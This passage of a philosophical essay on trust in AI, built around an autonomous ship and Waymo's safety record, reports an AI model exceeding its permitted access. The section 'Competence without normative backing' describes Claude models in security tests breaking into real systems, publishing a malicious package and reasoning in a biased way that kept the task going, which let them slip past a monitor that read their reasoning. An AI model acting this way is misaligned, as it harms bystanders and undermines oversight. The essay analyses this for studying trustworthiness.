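An *etiological function* comes from a thing's history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts benefited animals by pumping blood, and that benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives have the function of cutting for a similar reason, and also because they are designed to cut. The function sets a standard for how a heart or a knife is supposed to work in normal conditions.

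A system's design function can conflict with its etiological function, which comes from its history. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting AI whose design makes it crash whenever it meets a simple, common tumour. The AI works as designed, but we keep making such systems because earlier ones found tumours, so it fails the obligation that comes from that history. When the two functions conflict, the etiological function overrides the design function. This gives their account an advantage over one that derives a machine's commitments from its design alone. Under a design-only account, a manufacturer could make its collision-avoidance system trustworthy by declaring that the system was never meant to notice boats shorter than ten metres.

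Their approach also explains why the lists vary. A credit-scoring system should be explainable, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system need not explain much of its working to patients, who would understand little of it anyway. By the same reasoning, what MUM must explain to a marine biologist depends on what she can do with the explanation.

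The account is harder to apply to something new. No earlier submarine of MUM's kind has spent years surveying under the ice, so MUM has little history from which to get an etiological function if its type is "large autonomous submarine", but a long one if its type is "research vessel". An older type of machine can have too many candidate functions, since several of its effects may explain why people keep making it. Shipowners might buy collision-avoidance systems because they prevent collisions, save wages, or qualify for an insurance discount.

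### When the function works against the trustor

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, argues this point using YouTube's recommender system, whose job is to keep people watching. Researchers have linked the system to the disproportionate recommendation of conspiracy videos. If keeping people watching generates the obligations that matter, then a recommender that does so as dependably as possible is maximally trustworthy, which Carter thinks is plainly wrong. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only functions of representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours. But then they could no longer call AlphaCode trustworthy, because its function is to write useful computer programs, not to represent anything.

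Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function and so no such obligation. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered, and who is therefore a trustworthy gang member, however abhorrent the act. In their view, moral norms bear on whether and how we should use the recommender, but not on how trustworthy it is.

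This is defensible as a claim about the word, and it suits the three-place form of trust, since the gang boss and the victim would be trusting the man with different things. But the operator needs more than this. Suppose the system that steers close to fishing boats saves fuel, and owners keep buying it for that reason. On Kelp and Simion's account, it could be trustworthy when it comes to saving fuel, and even to avoiding collisions. The fishermen whose nets it ruins would disagree, and so would an operator who cared about them. To state what is wrong with the system, she has to say whose interests it should serve, and she can't learn that from its history.

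Rune Nyrup also objects that some machines have functions that work against the people who would trust them. He keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil obligations, but he thinks that when an AI system takes part in a social practice such as medical diagnosis, its obligations come from the norms that should govern its role there rather than from its functions. Kelp and Simion reply that some practices have unjust ends. They also argue that if playing a human role were enough to make a machine subject to moral norms, the robots that replaced factory workers would be subject to them too, which they find implausible.

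Nyrup's idea seems more promising for ships than this reply suggests. An officer on watch has to keep a lookout and give way when the rules require it, because other crews plan their movements expecting her to do so. They still need the same behaviour if a machine takes over the watch. As with the harbour pilot and the navigation system, we can hold the machine to the officer's standard without blaming it as we would blame her. We can likewise require a factory robot to stop when someone steps in front of it.

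Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and who survives because she is good at it. She was made to navigate, and navigating explains why she still exists, but she has no obligation to do it. Choi asks why a satellite navigation unit should have one. Kelp and Simion answer that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a unit that nobody installs in a car has breached no obligation. This limits when the obligation applies but does not explain why there is one.

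Carter is more willing to grant that a system has obligations, since he thinks "obligation" here means only what we mean when we say that a heart should pump blood. But meeting so weak a standard may not make a system trustworthy. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, are "not convinced" that a tool can have the kind of commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy. Like Holton, they connect trust with treating something as a person, so they think that someone who argues that an AI system is safe because it is only a tool should talk about its reliability.

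The navigator in Choi's example can object to the life the bioengineer planned for her, and we would be wrong to ignore her. A navigation unit has no life to plan, so we can judge it entirely by a standard we set. The operator needs only such a standard. For example, she can write that the ship must give way to vessels on its starboard side when the rules require it, and judge the ship by whether it does.

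Choi's other objection is about doing more than one has to. Suppose one device is obliged to navigate and another is not, but navigates just as dependably. The second seems at least as trustworthy, though on Simion and Kelp's account only obligations count. They reply by comparing two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer the nursery with stickers, but it is no more trustworthy. A nursery that serves more fruit may seem more trustworthy, but they think this is because nurseries ought to feed children healthily. Similarly, a ship that reports drifting containers to other vessels may be the better buy. It is more trustworthy only if reporting hazards is part of its task, which the operator can decide when she writes the task down.

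Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, requires goodwill from the people around the machine rather than from the machine itself. Trustworthiness then belongs to the whole network of the technology, its designers, the companies and the social and legal institutions involved. The technology has to be reliable and the people have to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. This could easily happen with ships. Engineers acting in good faith might test a detection system on the traffic near their own port, which is nearly all steel, and an equally well-meaning regulator might approve it based on those tests. Men in wooden boats further up the coast would then bear the risk of going undetected. An operator would catch this problem by requiring a minimum detection rate for wooden boats,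 but not by checking only for goodwill and working equipment.

### Competence without normative backing

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to get into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

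The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It got onto the internet and tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

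Breaking into strangers' systems took considerable competence. The model was also more than reliable enough in the narrow sense, since the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. But the break-ins were not part of what the testers wanted, and they were certainly not in the strangers' interests.

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown single pieces of the evidence, without what had come before, were much more likely to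 recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and that it had pursued the task recklessly.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. The company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, so the model assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

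Schmitz and Braun's example of bad normative backing was a machine that serves its maker instead of its user. The Claude models served nobody but their users, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done. But they pursued the task with too little regard for why people had set it or for anyone in the way. An autonomous ship could fail similarly by forcing its way through a fishing fleet to arrive on time.

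The testers share some of the blame, because none of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. But a person hired for such an exercise would not need a written rule against stealing from a bystander, and a system that does need one is less trustworthy. The case is also awkward for Kelp and Simion. Suppose the model's function was to capture the flag, and normal conditions for it were a sealed simulation. Then the configuration error took it out of normal conditions, and the obligations that come from its function no longer applied just when the owners of the real systems needed it to behave well.

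Part of the remedy seems to be teaching a system to fail acceptably. Anthropic developed training exercises with impossible tasks, in which a model was rewarded only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. It left these out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly on weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the resulting version more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the finished model averaged about 4.1, against 2.8 for a version trained with a wider range of exercises in appropriate behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own products, and it has signed an agreement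 with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

Normative backing was also harder to see than competence. Anthropic had audited the models before release, but had never given them an exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution. One of its monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about half when researchers showed it only the actions.

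### A specification for the ship

The operator ashore can now write down her requirements for the collision-avoidance system on her North Sea cargo ship. They must cover what the system does, where it operates, how it may fail and whose interests it serves. The figures below are invented, and a real operator would settle hers with engineers and the authorities.

1. *Task.* Detect other vessels, including wooden boats of six metres or more that broadcast no signal, and keep at least one nautical mile from them in open water, under the international collision rules. If the system can't do this, it must tell the operator at least ten minutes before she would need to act. The task does not include looking after the engine or entering port.

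2. *Operating conditions.* This route, by day or night, in waves of up to three metres and visibility of at least two nautical miles, with a clean camera lens and a link to shore that delays signals by less than two seconds. The system must check these conditions itself. When one of them no longer holds, it must alert the operator, slow down, warn nearby vessels and hold a course that they can predict.

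3. *Tolerable failures.* One unnecessary change of course per crossing is acceptable. So is a late arrival. The system may come within half a mile of another vessel without warning the operator at most once in 100,000 encounters. The loss of any single sensor must leave it able to reach a safe state. It must never alter its log or hand over control in order to shift blame.

4. *Whose interests count.* The safety of everyone at sea comes before the owner's schedule and fuel bill, and fishermen's nets come before the schedule too. If the system detects people in distress, it must alert the operator and the rescue services at once. It may send data to the manufacturer only as the owner has agreed.

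The first three items cover narrow reliability and competence, and the last covers most of the normative backing, which also includes the rule about logs. She allows unnecessary turns because a system that never turned without need would probably miss some boats. She would have liked to write "never" for the near approaches, but nobody could show that a system met that standard, and even showing a rate of one in 100,000 will take some work.

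The instruction for what to do outside the operating conditions is short but important. A careless specification would allow a ship to stop dead whenever its camera failed, which could be dangerous in a busy shipping lane. The instruction is also the only item in the specification that applies to situations nobody has thought of. Several of Schmitz and Braun's interviewees doubted that a system could cope with circumstances its makers had not trained it for, and one thought that such circumstances could be endless at sea. The operator can't list them all, so she requires the ship to do something modest and predictable when it meets one.

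The ship now breaches the second item of her specification if it carries on at full speed with salt clouding the camera lens and raises no alarm, even on a night when there are no boats to hit.

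## What an operator must do to track trustworthiness

The operator ashore now has a specification, so she knows what would make her ship trustworthy. She may still trust the ship for reasons unrelated to whether it meets that specification. Suppose her company has spent four million euros on the collision-avoidance system and promised a customer that the ship will sail without a crew by spring, and she wants to keep her job. These are reasons to want to trust the ship, but they don't make it more likely to detect a wooden boat.

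### Reasons of the right kind

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that nobody can fully trust someone for reasons like these. The argument has three steps:

1. To trust someone fully to do something, you have to believe that they will do it.
2. You can't believe something for reasons that you don't think bear on whether it is true.
3. The usefulness of trusting someone doesn't bear on whether they will do what you trust them to do.

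It follows that full trust needs reasons that concern the trustee's trustworthiness in the matter at hand.

Richard Holton rejects the first step. He describes a drama-class exercise in which someone stands in a circle of people, closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. She may be very unsure that they will catch her, but decide to trust them anyway for the sake of the group. Hieronymi agrees that she can decide to fall, but calls this *entrusting* herself to the others in a state of doubt, which is less than full trust. She could dismiss her fear as irrational if she believed they would catch her, but while she is in doubt the fear is reasonable, and she can only tell herself why the fall is worth the risk.

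Operators often have to act despite doubt, as the team that lost Ran did. The value of the measurements can justify launching a submarine, but it doesn't justify worrying less or leaving out the search plan. If a team mistakes the value of the data for evidence that the submarine is reliable, the people who most need the data end up trusting the submarine most.

Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, doubts that entrusting is a lesser kind of trust. If a teenager learns that you lent him the car without believing he would look after it, he might complain that you didn't really trust him, but he might equally say that you must have trusted him a great deal. Carter adds that you don't stop trusting him if you buy extra insurance for the weekend, since this only limits the damage if he lets you down. Similarly, the owner of a submarine can insure it heavily however much she trusts it, so we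 can't judge her confidence by the size of the policy.

Philosophers call trust *therapeutic* if its purpose is to make the trustee more trustworthy. *Trust, hope and empowerment* (McGeer 2008) defends therapeutic trust against Hieronymi's kind of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the defence, people who learn that someone hopes for the best from them may come to see themselves differently and try to live up to that hope. If they are likely to respond this way, trusting them raises the chance of success, which does bear on whether they will do the job. Philip Pettit describes a less noble mechanism with the same effect. People enjoy being esteemed, and trust is a sign of esteem, so they behave well to keep it.

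Both mechanisms need a trustee who responds to trust. Let *p* be the probability that the trustee does the task if you trust it, and *q* the probability if you don't. For the teenager, *p* may well be higher than *q*. The collision-avoidance system calculates the same manoeuvre whether or not the operator trusts it, so for the system alone, *p* equals *q*. For the ship as a whole, *q* may even be higher than *p*, because an operator who distrusts the system will watch the camera picture and step in when the system misses something.

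Some AI systems respond to being relied on, but the language model that traded on inside information became less trustworthy when it was relied on. An operator who hopes to improve a system by telling it how much she relies on it should first test how it responds. The people around a machine can also respond to trust. For example, a new manufacturer may work harder for the first customer who places a large order. This gives the customer a reason to expect a better system next year, but she still needs evidence about the one she has now.

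Hieronymi finds a further puzzle in trust between people. Suppose a friend says she is innocent of some mistake, and you believe her only because you have calculated that she usually tells the truth. You are treating her "like a good thermometer", an image Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Richard Moran, and she could fairly say that you don't trust her at all. An operator doesn't slight a navigation system by treating it this way, and only has to worry about whether it is reliable.

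### Whether the operator must be able to state her grounds

Even if all an operator's reasons for trust bear on the machine, *internalists* hold that her trust is rational only if she can access those reasons, at least when she stops to reflect. Russell Hardin, for example, describes a trustor who roughly estimates how likely the other person is to be trustworthy and corrects that estimate as evidence comes in. *Externalists* think it is enough that a reliable process produced the operator's trust, even if she couldn't say what the process was. *Believing on Trust* defends such a view about the beliefs we take from other people.

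In a hypothetical case, Birgit, a chief engineer with thirty years' experience, now listens to an autonomous ship's engine room through microphones. Some nights she feels uneasy and asks for an inspection, though she can't say what has changed. Over 100 nights, inspectors check the engine whether she asks or not. They find a fault on 18 of the 20 nights when she is uneasy and on 2 of the 80 when she is not, so her confidence is right on 78 of those 80 nights. An externalist can call her confidence rational because of that record, while an internalist like Hardin would want to know what estimate she had made and from what evidence.

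Birgit's case supports the externalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many writers think our reasons for trust are too numerous and subtle to consider them all consciously. Asking Birgit to put hers into words might only make her worse at her job. Internalists can reply that people should be able to defend their trust when a lot depends on it. The operator who has seen two hundred quiet crossings also feels calm, and her calm may feel just like Birgit's. Neither woman can tell by introspection whether a reliable process produced her confidence. The inspectors' figures can settle that question for Birgit, but nobody has collected such figures for the operator.

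So someone needs grounds they can state, though it doesn't have to be Birgit. Her employer can rely on her unease once it has the figures. When she goes off duty, she can give the next engineer a list of readings but not the feeling. The crews of the fishing boats, who never agreed to rely on her ear, are entitled to an answer if they ask why the ship sailed. Externalism better explains what makes trust track a machine's condition, but internalism is closer to what an operator owes the people she puts at risk.

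Another objection to internalism is that it makes rational trust incomplete. Someone who stays open to evidence against her brother does not trust him completely, and that might damage their relationship. The objection is weak for machines, because there is no such relationship to protect.

Trust fails Annette Baier's test if the relationship would break down once you knew what the other party was relying on to maintain it. Suppose the operator keeps her confidence in the ship's manufacturer only because the manufacturer hides its list of near misses. Her trust fails the test because she would stop trusting the company if she found out. It is hard to investigate this between friends without already having stopped trusting, but a customer can ask for the list before she signs the contract.

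### Success, competence and aptness

Trust can turn out well by luck, as it would for Jonas, who chose his submarine by the look of its hull. In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter distinguishes lucky trust from skilful trust by treating trust as a performance with an aim, like archery. He writes about trust between people and sets aside trust in objects such as ropes, but most of his distinctions also apply to an operator's trust in a machine.

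Trust is *successful* if the trustee takes care of the task, as Jonas's submarine would if it surveyed the seabed and returned.

Trust is *competent* if it comes from a disposition to trust successfully often enough. How often is enough depends on the activity. A baseball player who hits safely three times in ten can be a competent hitter, but someone who falls off her bicycle half the time can't ride it. Carter judges competence only when the trustor is thinking clearly and nobody has tricked or forced her into trusting. The risk to her, and the effort and skill the task demands of the trustee, must also be within normal bounds. Ines, who had researched her submarine carefully, trusted competently even if she lost it to the hidden flaw in the seal.

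Trust is *apt* if it succeeds because it is competent. In Carter's example, a detective, Pazzi, relies on a museum curator who has always been trustworthy to help him catch an art thief. The thief turns out to be the curator's lover. The curator tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. An operator's trust in a collision-avoidance system can also succeed by luck. Suppose she has checked the system thoroughly, but an update last night introduced a fault. The detection program now starts properly only if one of two other programs happens to finish loading first. Tonight it does, and the ship avoids every collision. Her trust was competent and it succeeded, but it was not apt, because its success depended on the order in which the programs loaded.

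Apt trust can still be fragile. Carter's Mr X has read too many books about making deals and overestimates his influence over people. He shares some information with Mrs Y, who keeps it to herself, as people in that situation usually do. But he would just as happily have given her information she could have sold for a fortune. Suppose a captain, Lena, sends her autonomous ship across on a clear night because it did well in good trials. The crossing succeeds for the reasons she expected, so her trust is apt. But she doesn't know where the trials stop being informative, and would have sent the ship into thick fog just as readily.

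Carter therefore adds a second level, *convictive* trust, in which the trustor also judges the risk that her trust will not be apt and lets that judgment guide her decision. Another captain, Oskar, knows that the trials covered only visibility of two nautical miles or more. He sends his ship out because the forecast is for five, and would have kept it in port if the forecast had been for one.

The operator's judgment must be correct, and it must also guide the decision. Carter imagines Sherlock Holmes accurately assessing the risk of trusting Mrs Hudson with a task, then tossing a coin to decide because he is bored. Something similar happens in a company when a manager fixes a ship's sailing date before a safety engineer writes a careful risk assessment. Every line of the assessment may be right, but it played no part in the decision to sail.

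Nobody can assess every risk. Carter, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, says that an athlete doesn't need to consider whether an earthquake is about to strike, and that someone who lends money online can assume the world's banking systems won't crash. Oskar can similarly assume that the navigation satellites will stay in orbit. In most waters, it also seems reasonable to assume that their signals will reach his ship, but if other ships on the route have reported jamming, he has to check for it. He may also need to check more than he would for a ship with a crew, since people on board might notice a problem he hadn't thought of.

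### Whether the trust would fall if the system got worse

The test for tracking, which Tom's trust passed and Mara's failed, is a counterfactual question, about what would happen if things were different:

*If the system became worse at the task, would the operator trust it less? And if it stayed as good as it is, would she go on trusting it as much?*

The second half matters because some operators lose confidence after every harmless false alarm. Their trust would fall if the system got worse, but it also falls when the system hasn't changed.

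Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a causal test instead. They treat trust as confidence that a system will keep to a contract, which states what the user expects of it, much as the operator's specification does. They call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, that is, if someone could, at least in theory, change how much the user trusts the system by changing its ability to keep to the contract.

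Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a model with an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better interfaces. But if a user trusts a model because of its interface, her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. The model may still be excellent and perform as she expects. They cite research in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

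The example also shows that the counterfactual test is ambiguous. Suppose an operator trusts her ship because its control screen is well designed. Would she trust it less if its detection system were worse? We should imagine someone making the detection system worse while leaving the manufacturer's budget and the screen unchanged, in which case her trust would not change. It would be a mistake to answer that she would trust the ship less on the grounds that a worse detection system would probably mean the manufacturer had less money and so made a worse screen too. The causal test requires the first reading, so it is a useful guide to applying the counterfactual test.

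The causal test is too easy to pass if it only requires that some change to the system would affect the user's trust. Almost any operator would lose confidence if her ship began sailing in circles, but an operator ashore would not notice salt on the camera lens. If salt is much more likely, her ability to notice circling should not reassure her. For each item in her specification, she can ask how the ship might begin to breach it and how she would know.

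Jacovi and colleagues base an experiment on their definition. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Suppose a shipping company tries this in a simulator. Its operators rate their trust in the system at 85 out of 100. The company secretly reduces the system's detection rate for wooden boats from 98 per cent to 60 per cent, and after another day of crossings the average rating is 83. Hardly any of the trust seems warranted. But if the screen only shows boats the system detects, the operators had almost no chance of noticing, and the company should probably change the screen before it blames them. Operators can also overreact, as they would if a slight fault lowered their rating to 5.

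The simulator is also a problem because it puts no one in physical danger. Jacovi and colleagues hold that people can trust a system only if they see some risk in depending on it. Operators might be more attentive at sea, or they might be less attentive on their two-hundredth crossing than when they know researchers are studying them.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Even if an operator's trust would fall when her system got worse, it might fall too little, or be too high to begin with. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) distinguish several ways trust can fail to match what a system can do. We could measure these mismatches by asking operators how often they expect the system to detect a wooden boat, and comparing their answers with how often it does. This would measure only the predictive part of trust,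 which is the easiest part to check.

*Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust in a system and the system's capability. If the system detects 90 per cent of wooden boats and the operator expects 98 per cent, she overtrusts it by 8 percentage points. If she expects 70 per cent, she undertrusts it by 20. Lee and See connect overtrust with misuse, when people rely on automation that can't do the task adequately, and undertrust with disuse, when they reject automation that can.

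*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an operator supervises three ships that detect 98, 80 and 62 per cent of wooden boats, and she expects 82, 80 and 78 per cent. Her expectations are right on average, since both sets of figures average 80, but she expects a difference of only 4 points between the best and worst ships when the actual difference is 36. If she can watch only one ship closely, she is unlikely to feel strongly about which one to choose.

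*Functional specificity* is the degree to which an operator's trust distinguishes between the parts or functions of a system. Suppose a ship detects 99.9 per cent of steel vessels and 80 per cent of wooden boats, and that 95 per cent of the vessels it meets are steel and the rest are wooden. It detects about 98.9 per cent of all vessels. An operator who expects it to detect 99 per cent of each type is almost perfectly calibrated for the system as a whole, but overestimates its detection rate for wooden boats by 19 percentage points.

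*Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in the system's trustworthiness from one moment or situation to the next. Suppose the system detects 98 per cent of wooden boats when the camera lens is clean and 60 per cent when it has salt on it, which happens one night in ten. The average is 94.2 per cent, so an operator who expects 94 per cent every night is about right over the year. But she undertrusts the system by 4 percentage points on most nights and overtrusts it by 34 on nights when the lens has salt on it and the system is most likely to miss a boat.

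The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See mention, involved a failure of this last kind. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day without the crew stepping in. The crew may have had good reason to trust the system in general, but they kept trusting it after it malfunctioned.

An operator's usual level of trust may matter less than how readily it changes with the automation's capability. Lee and See describe studies in which some people's trust changed a great deal as the capability changed, while other people's hardly changed. They also report an experiment in which people who scored high for complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. So operators may not need to be suspicious by temperament, though this was one condition of one experiment,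 and Lee and See call the result unexpected.

### Signs that bad systems can show too

To adjust her trust, an operator needs evidence about qualities she can't see directly, such as whether a ship will give way to a wooden boat months from now. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta studied the same problem in trust between people. We can't observe honesty, so we look for signs of it, such as a steady gaze or a good suit. But dishonest people know what we look for and can wear a good suit too. Anyone deciding whom to trust therefore also has to judge which signs are reliable.

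Taxi drivers in dangerous cities have to judge which passengers to trust many times a night. A careful driver may stop only for people waiting on well-lit corners, and honest passengers learn to wait there. Eventually robbers learn to do the same, and waiting on a well-lit corner becomes a weak sign of honesty.

A machine does not usually set out to fool its buyer, but people who want to sell it choose what she sees. They can give a poor system a handsome control screen, a confident brochure and a demonstration in calm water. A sign is strong evidence only if good systems show it much more often than bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

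*P*(good | sign) = *P*(sign | good) × *P*(good) ÷ [*P*(sign | good) × *P*(good) + *P*(sign | bad) × *P*(bad)]

*P*(good | sign) is the probability that a system is good, given that it shows the sign. Suppose an operator is choosing from 200 collision-avoidance systems, of which 100 are good and 100 are bad. An attractive control screen is the sign, and 95 of the good systems and 90 of the bad ones have it. If she picks one of these 185 systems, *P*(good | sign) is 95/185, so her confidence that the system is good should rise from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent.

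Now suppose she tests each system by having it steer past unlit wooden boats at night, and 95 of the good systems pass but only 10 of the bad ones do. Of the 105 systems that pass, 95 are good, so her confidence in a system that passes should rise to about 90 per cent. Good systems are as likely to pass the test as to have the screen, so the test is much better evidence only because bad systems seldom pass it.

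She can't make up for weak signs just by collecting more. Ten signs as weak as the screen would raise her confidence from 50 to about 63 per cent, and only if they were independent. A good screen, a smart brochure and a polite sales team probably all come from the same marketing budget, so together they may be worth little more than one sign.

Even with the good test, how confident the operator should be after a pass depends on how many of the systems are good to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 systems were good, 19 of them would pass, along with 18 of the 180 bad ones. A pass would then bring her confidence to 51 per cent, no higher than the attractive screen did when half the systems were good.

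Tests can also get weaker with use, as the well-lit corner did. Once manufacturers know where she puts the boats, they can tune their systems to that course. If tuning let 60 of the 100 bad systems pass, a pass would raise her confidence only from 50 to 61 per cent. She can slow this by changing the course each time without announcing the new layout.

She can use the same method after she has chosen a ship. Suppose she pays a fisherman to take a six-metre wooden boat out near the route on nights she picks at random, keep a safe distance from the ship's course, and phone in his position. She then checks whether his boat appears on her screen. The system misses it 2 per cent of the time when the lens is clean and 40 per cent of the time when the lens has salt on it. Since the lens has salt on it one night in ten, a single miss should raise her estimate of the probability that there is salt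 on it tonight from 10 to 69 per cent.

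## Judging a system by its record

The fisherman's boat tests one ability on a few nights. The operator ashore also has a longer record of her ship crossing the North Sea two hundred times without a collision, which is some evidence that the ship is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how many collisions an unsafe ship would have had by now, and on whether the next crossing will be like the last two hundred.

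### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the ship has the same probability *p* of a collision on every crossing, and the crossings are independent. The probability of *n* crossings without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5 per cent, the ship would have had less than one chance in 28,000 of completing 200 clean crossings, so the operator can dismiss that possibility. She can't dismiss a *p* of 0.1 per cent, which would have given the ship an 82 per cent chance.

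By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure rate that would give a clean run one chance in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has had no failures in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For the operator's ship, which has made 200 crossings without a collision, the bound is 1.5 per cent, or one collision in about 67 crossings. A ship with that rate would be dangerous, but about one in twenty such ships would still complete 200 crossings without a collision. The true rate for the operator's ship may be far lower than the bound. If there had been one collision, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*.

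Her specification is stricter than this. It allows the ship to come within half a mile of another vessel without warning at most once in 100,000 encounters, and she would need 300,000 encounters without a failure to show that the ship meets it. If the ship meets 30 vessels per crossing, it has had 6,000 encounters so far, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 2,000. At one crossing a day, 300,000 encounters would take more than 27 years. If one vessel in twenty is a wooden boat, only 300 of the 6,000 encounters were with wooden boats, and the bound for those is 1 per cent.

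Even these figures are reliable only if somebody would have noticed a failure. The ship's log does not include boats that the system never detected, so a close pass by one of them could be missing from the record.

Short journeys build up a record faster. A harbour ferry that made 40 autonomous crossings a day would complete 14,600 in a year, and a year without failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 4,900 crossings. That would be good evidence about frequent docking faults, but much weaker evidence about a fault that sinks the ferry once in 50,000 crossings. Submarines that work under ice build up a record much more slowly. The submarine Ran had completed several dives under the Thwaites Glacier when it disappeared, and even ten successful dives could not have ruled out a one-in-four chance of loss on each dive.

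### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

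Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes more driving than showing that it is below some limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the random error in a count of *k* events is roughly 1.96/√*k* as a proportion of the count, so an error of 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's estimates ran from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what had to be shown. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, since existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

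Ten years later, one fleet has driven that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities through June 2026. The fleet had driven about 50 million of those miles since March, so it must have passed 275 million in the first half of July.

This does not settle whether the system causes fewer deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just meet Kalra and Paddock's standard. Waymo's main comparison combines fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes motorways and country roads, while the company's human benchmarks are for surface streets.

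The evidence on injuries is much stronger. By March, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94 per cent. Those figures imply about 3 crashes instead of 50. With so few crashes, chance may have exaggerated the reduction, but if the benchmark is right, the true figure is unlikely to be smaller than about 84 per cent. The counts are larger for injuries of any severity. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September figure of 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

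These are a company's figures about its own product, and they depend on which human drivers it chooses for comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) describes matching the human data to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. An independent study also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

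Empty cars probably explain little of the difference in injuries. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so a crash on those miles can injure fewer people. But Waymo (2026) also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, the same reduction as for injuries, and whether an airbag goes off depends mainly on how hard the crash is.

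All the comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them. This avoids arguments about blame, but it means some of Waymo's crashes reveal nothing about its driving. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes from part of 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off.

A passenger in Phoenix therefore has good evidence that she is less likely to be injured than with an average human driver on the same streets. The company collected most of this evidence by carrying people like her, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's claim that it could not be collected in advance. Passengers during the first few million miles had to rely on something else.

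### The chance of another clean run

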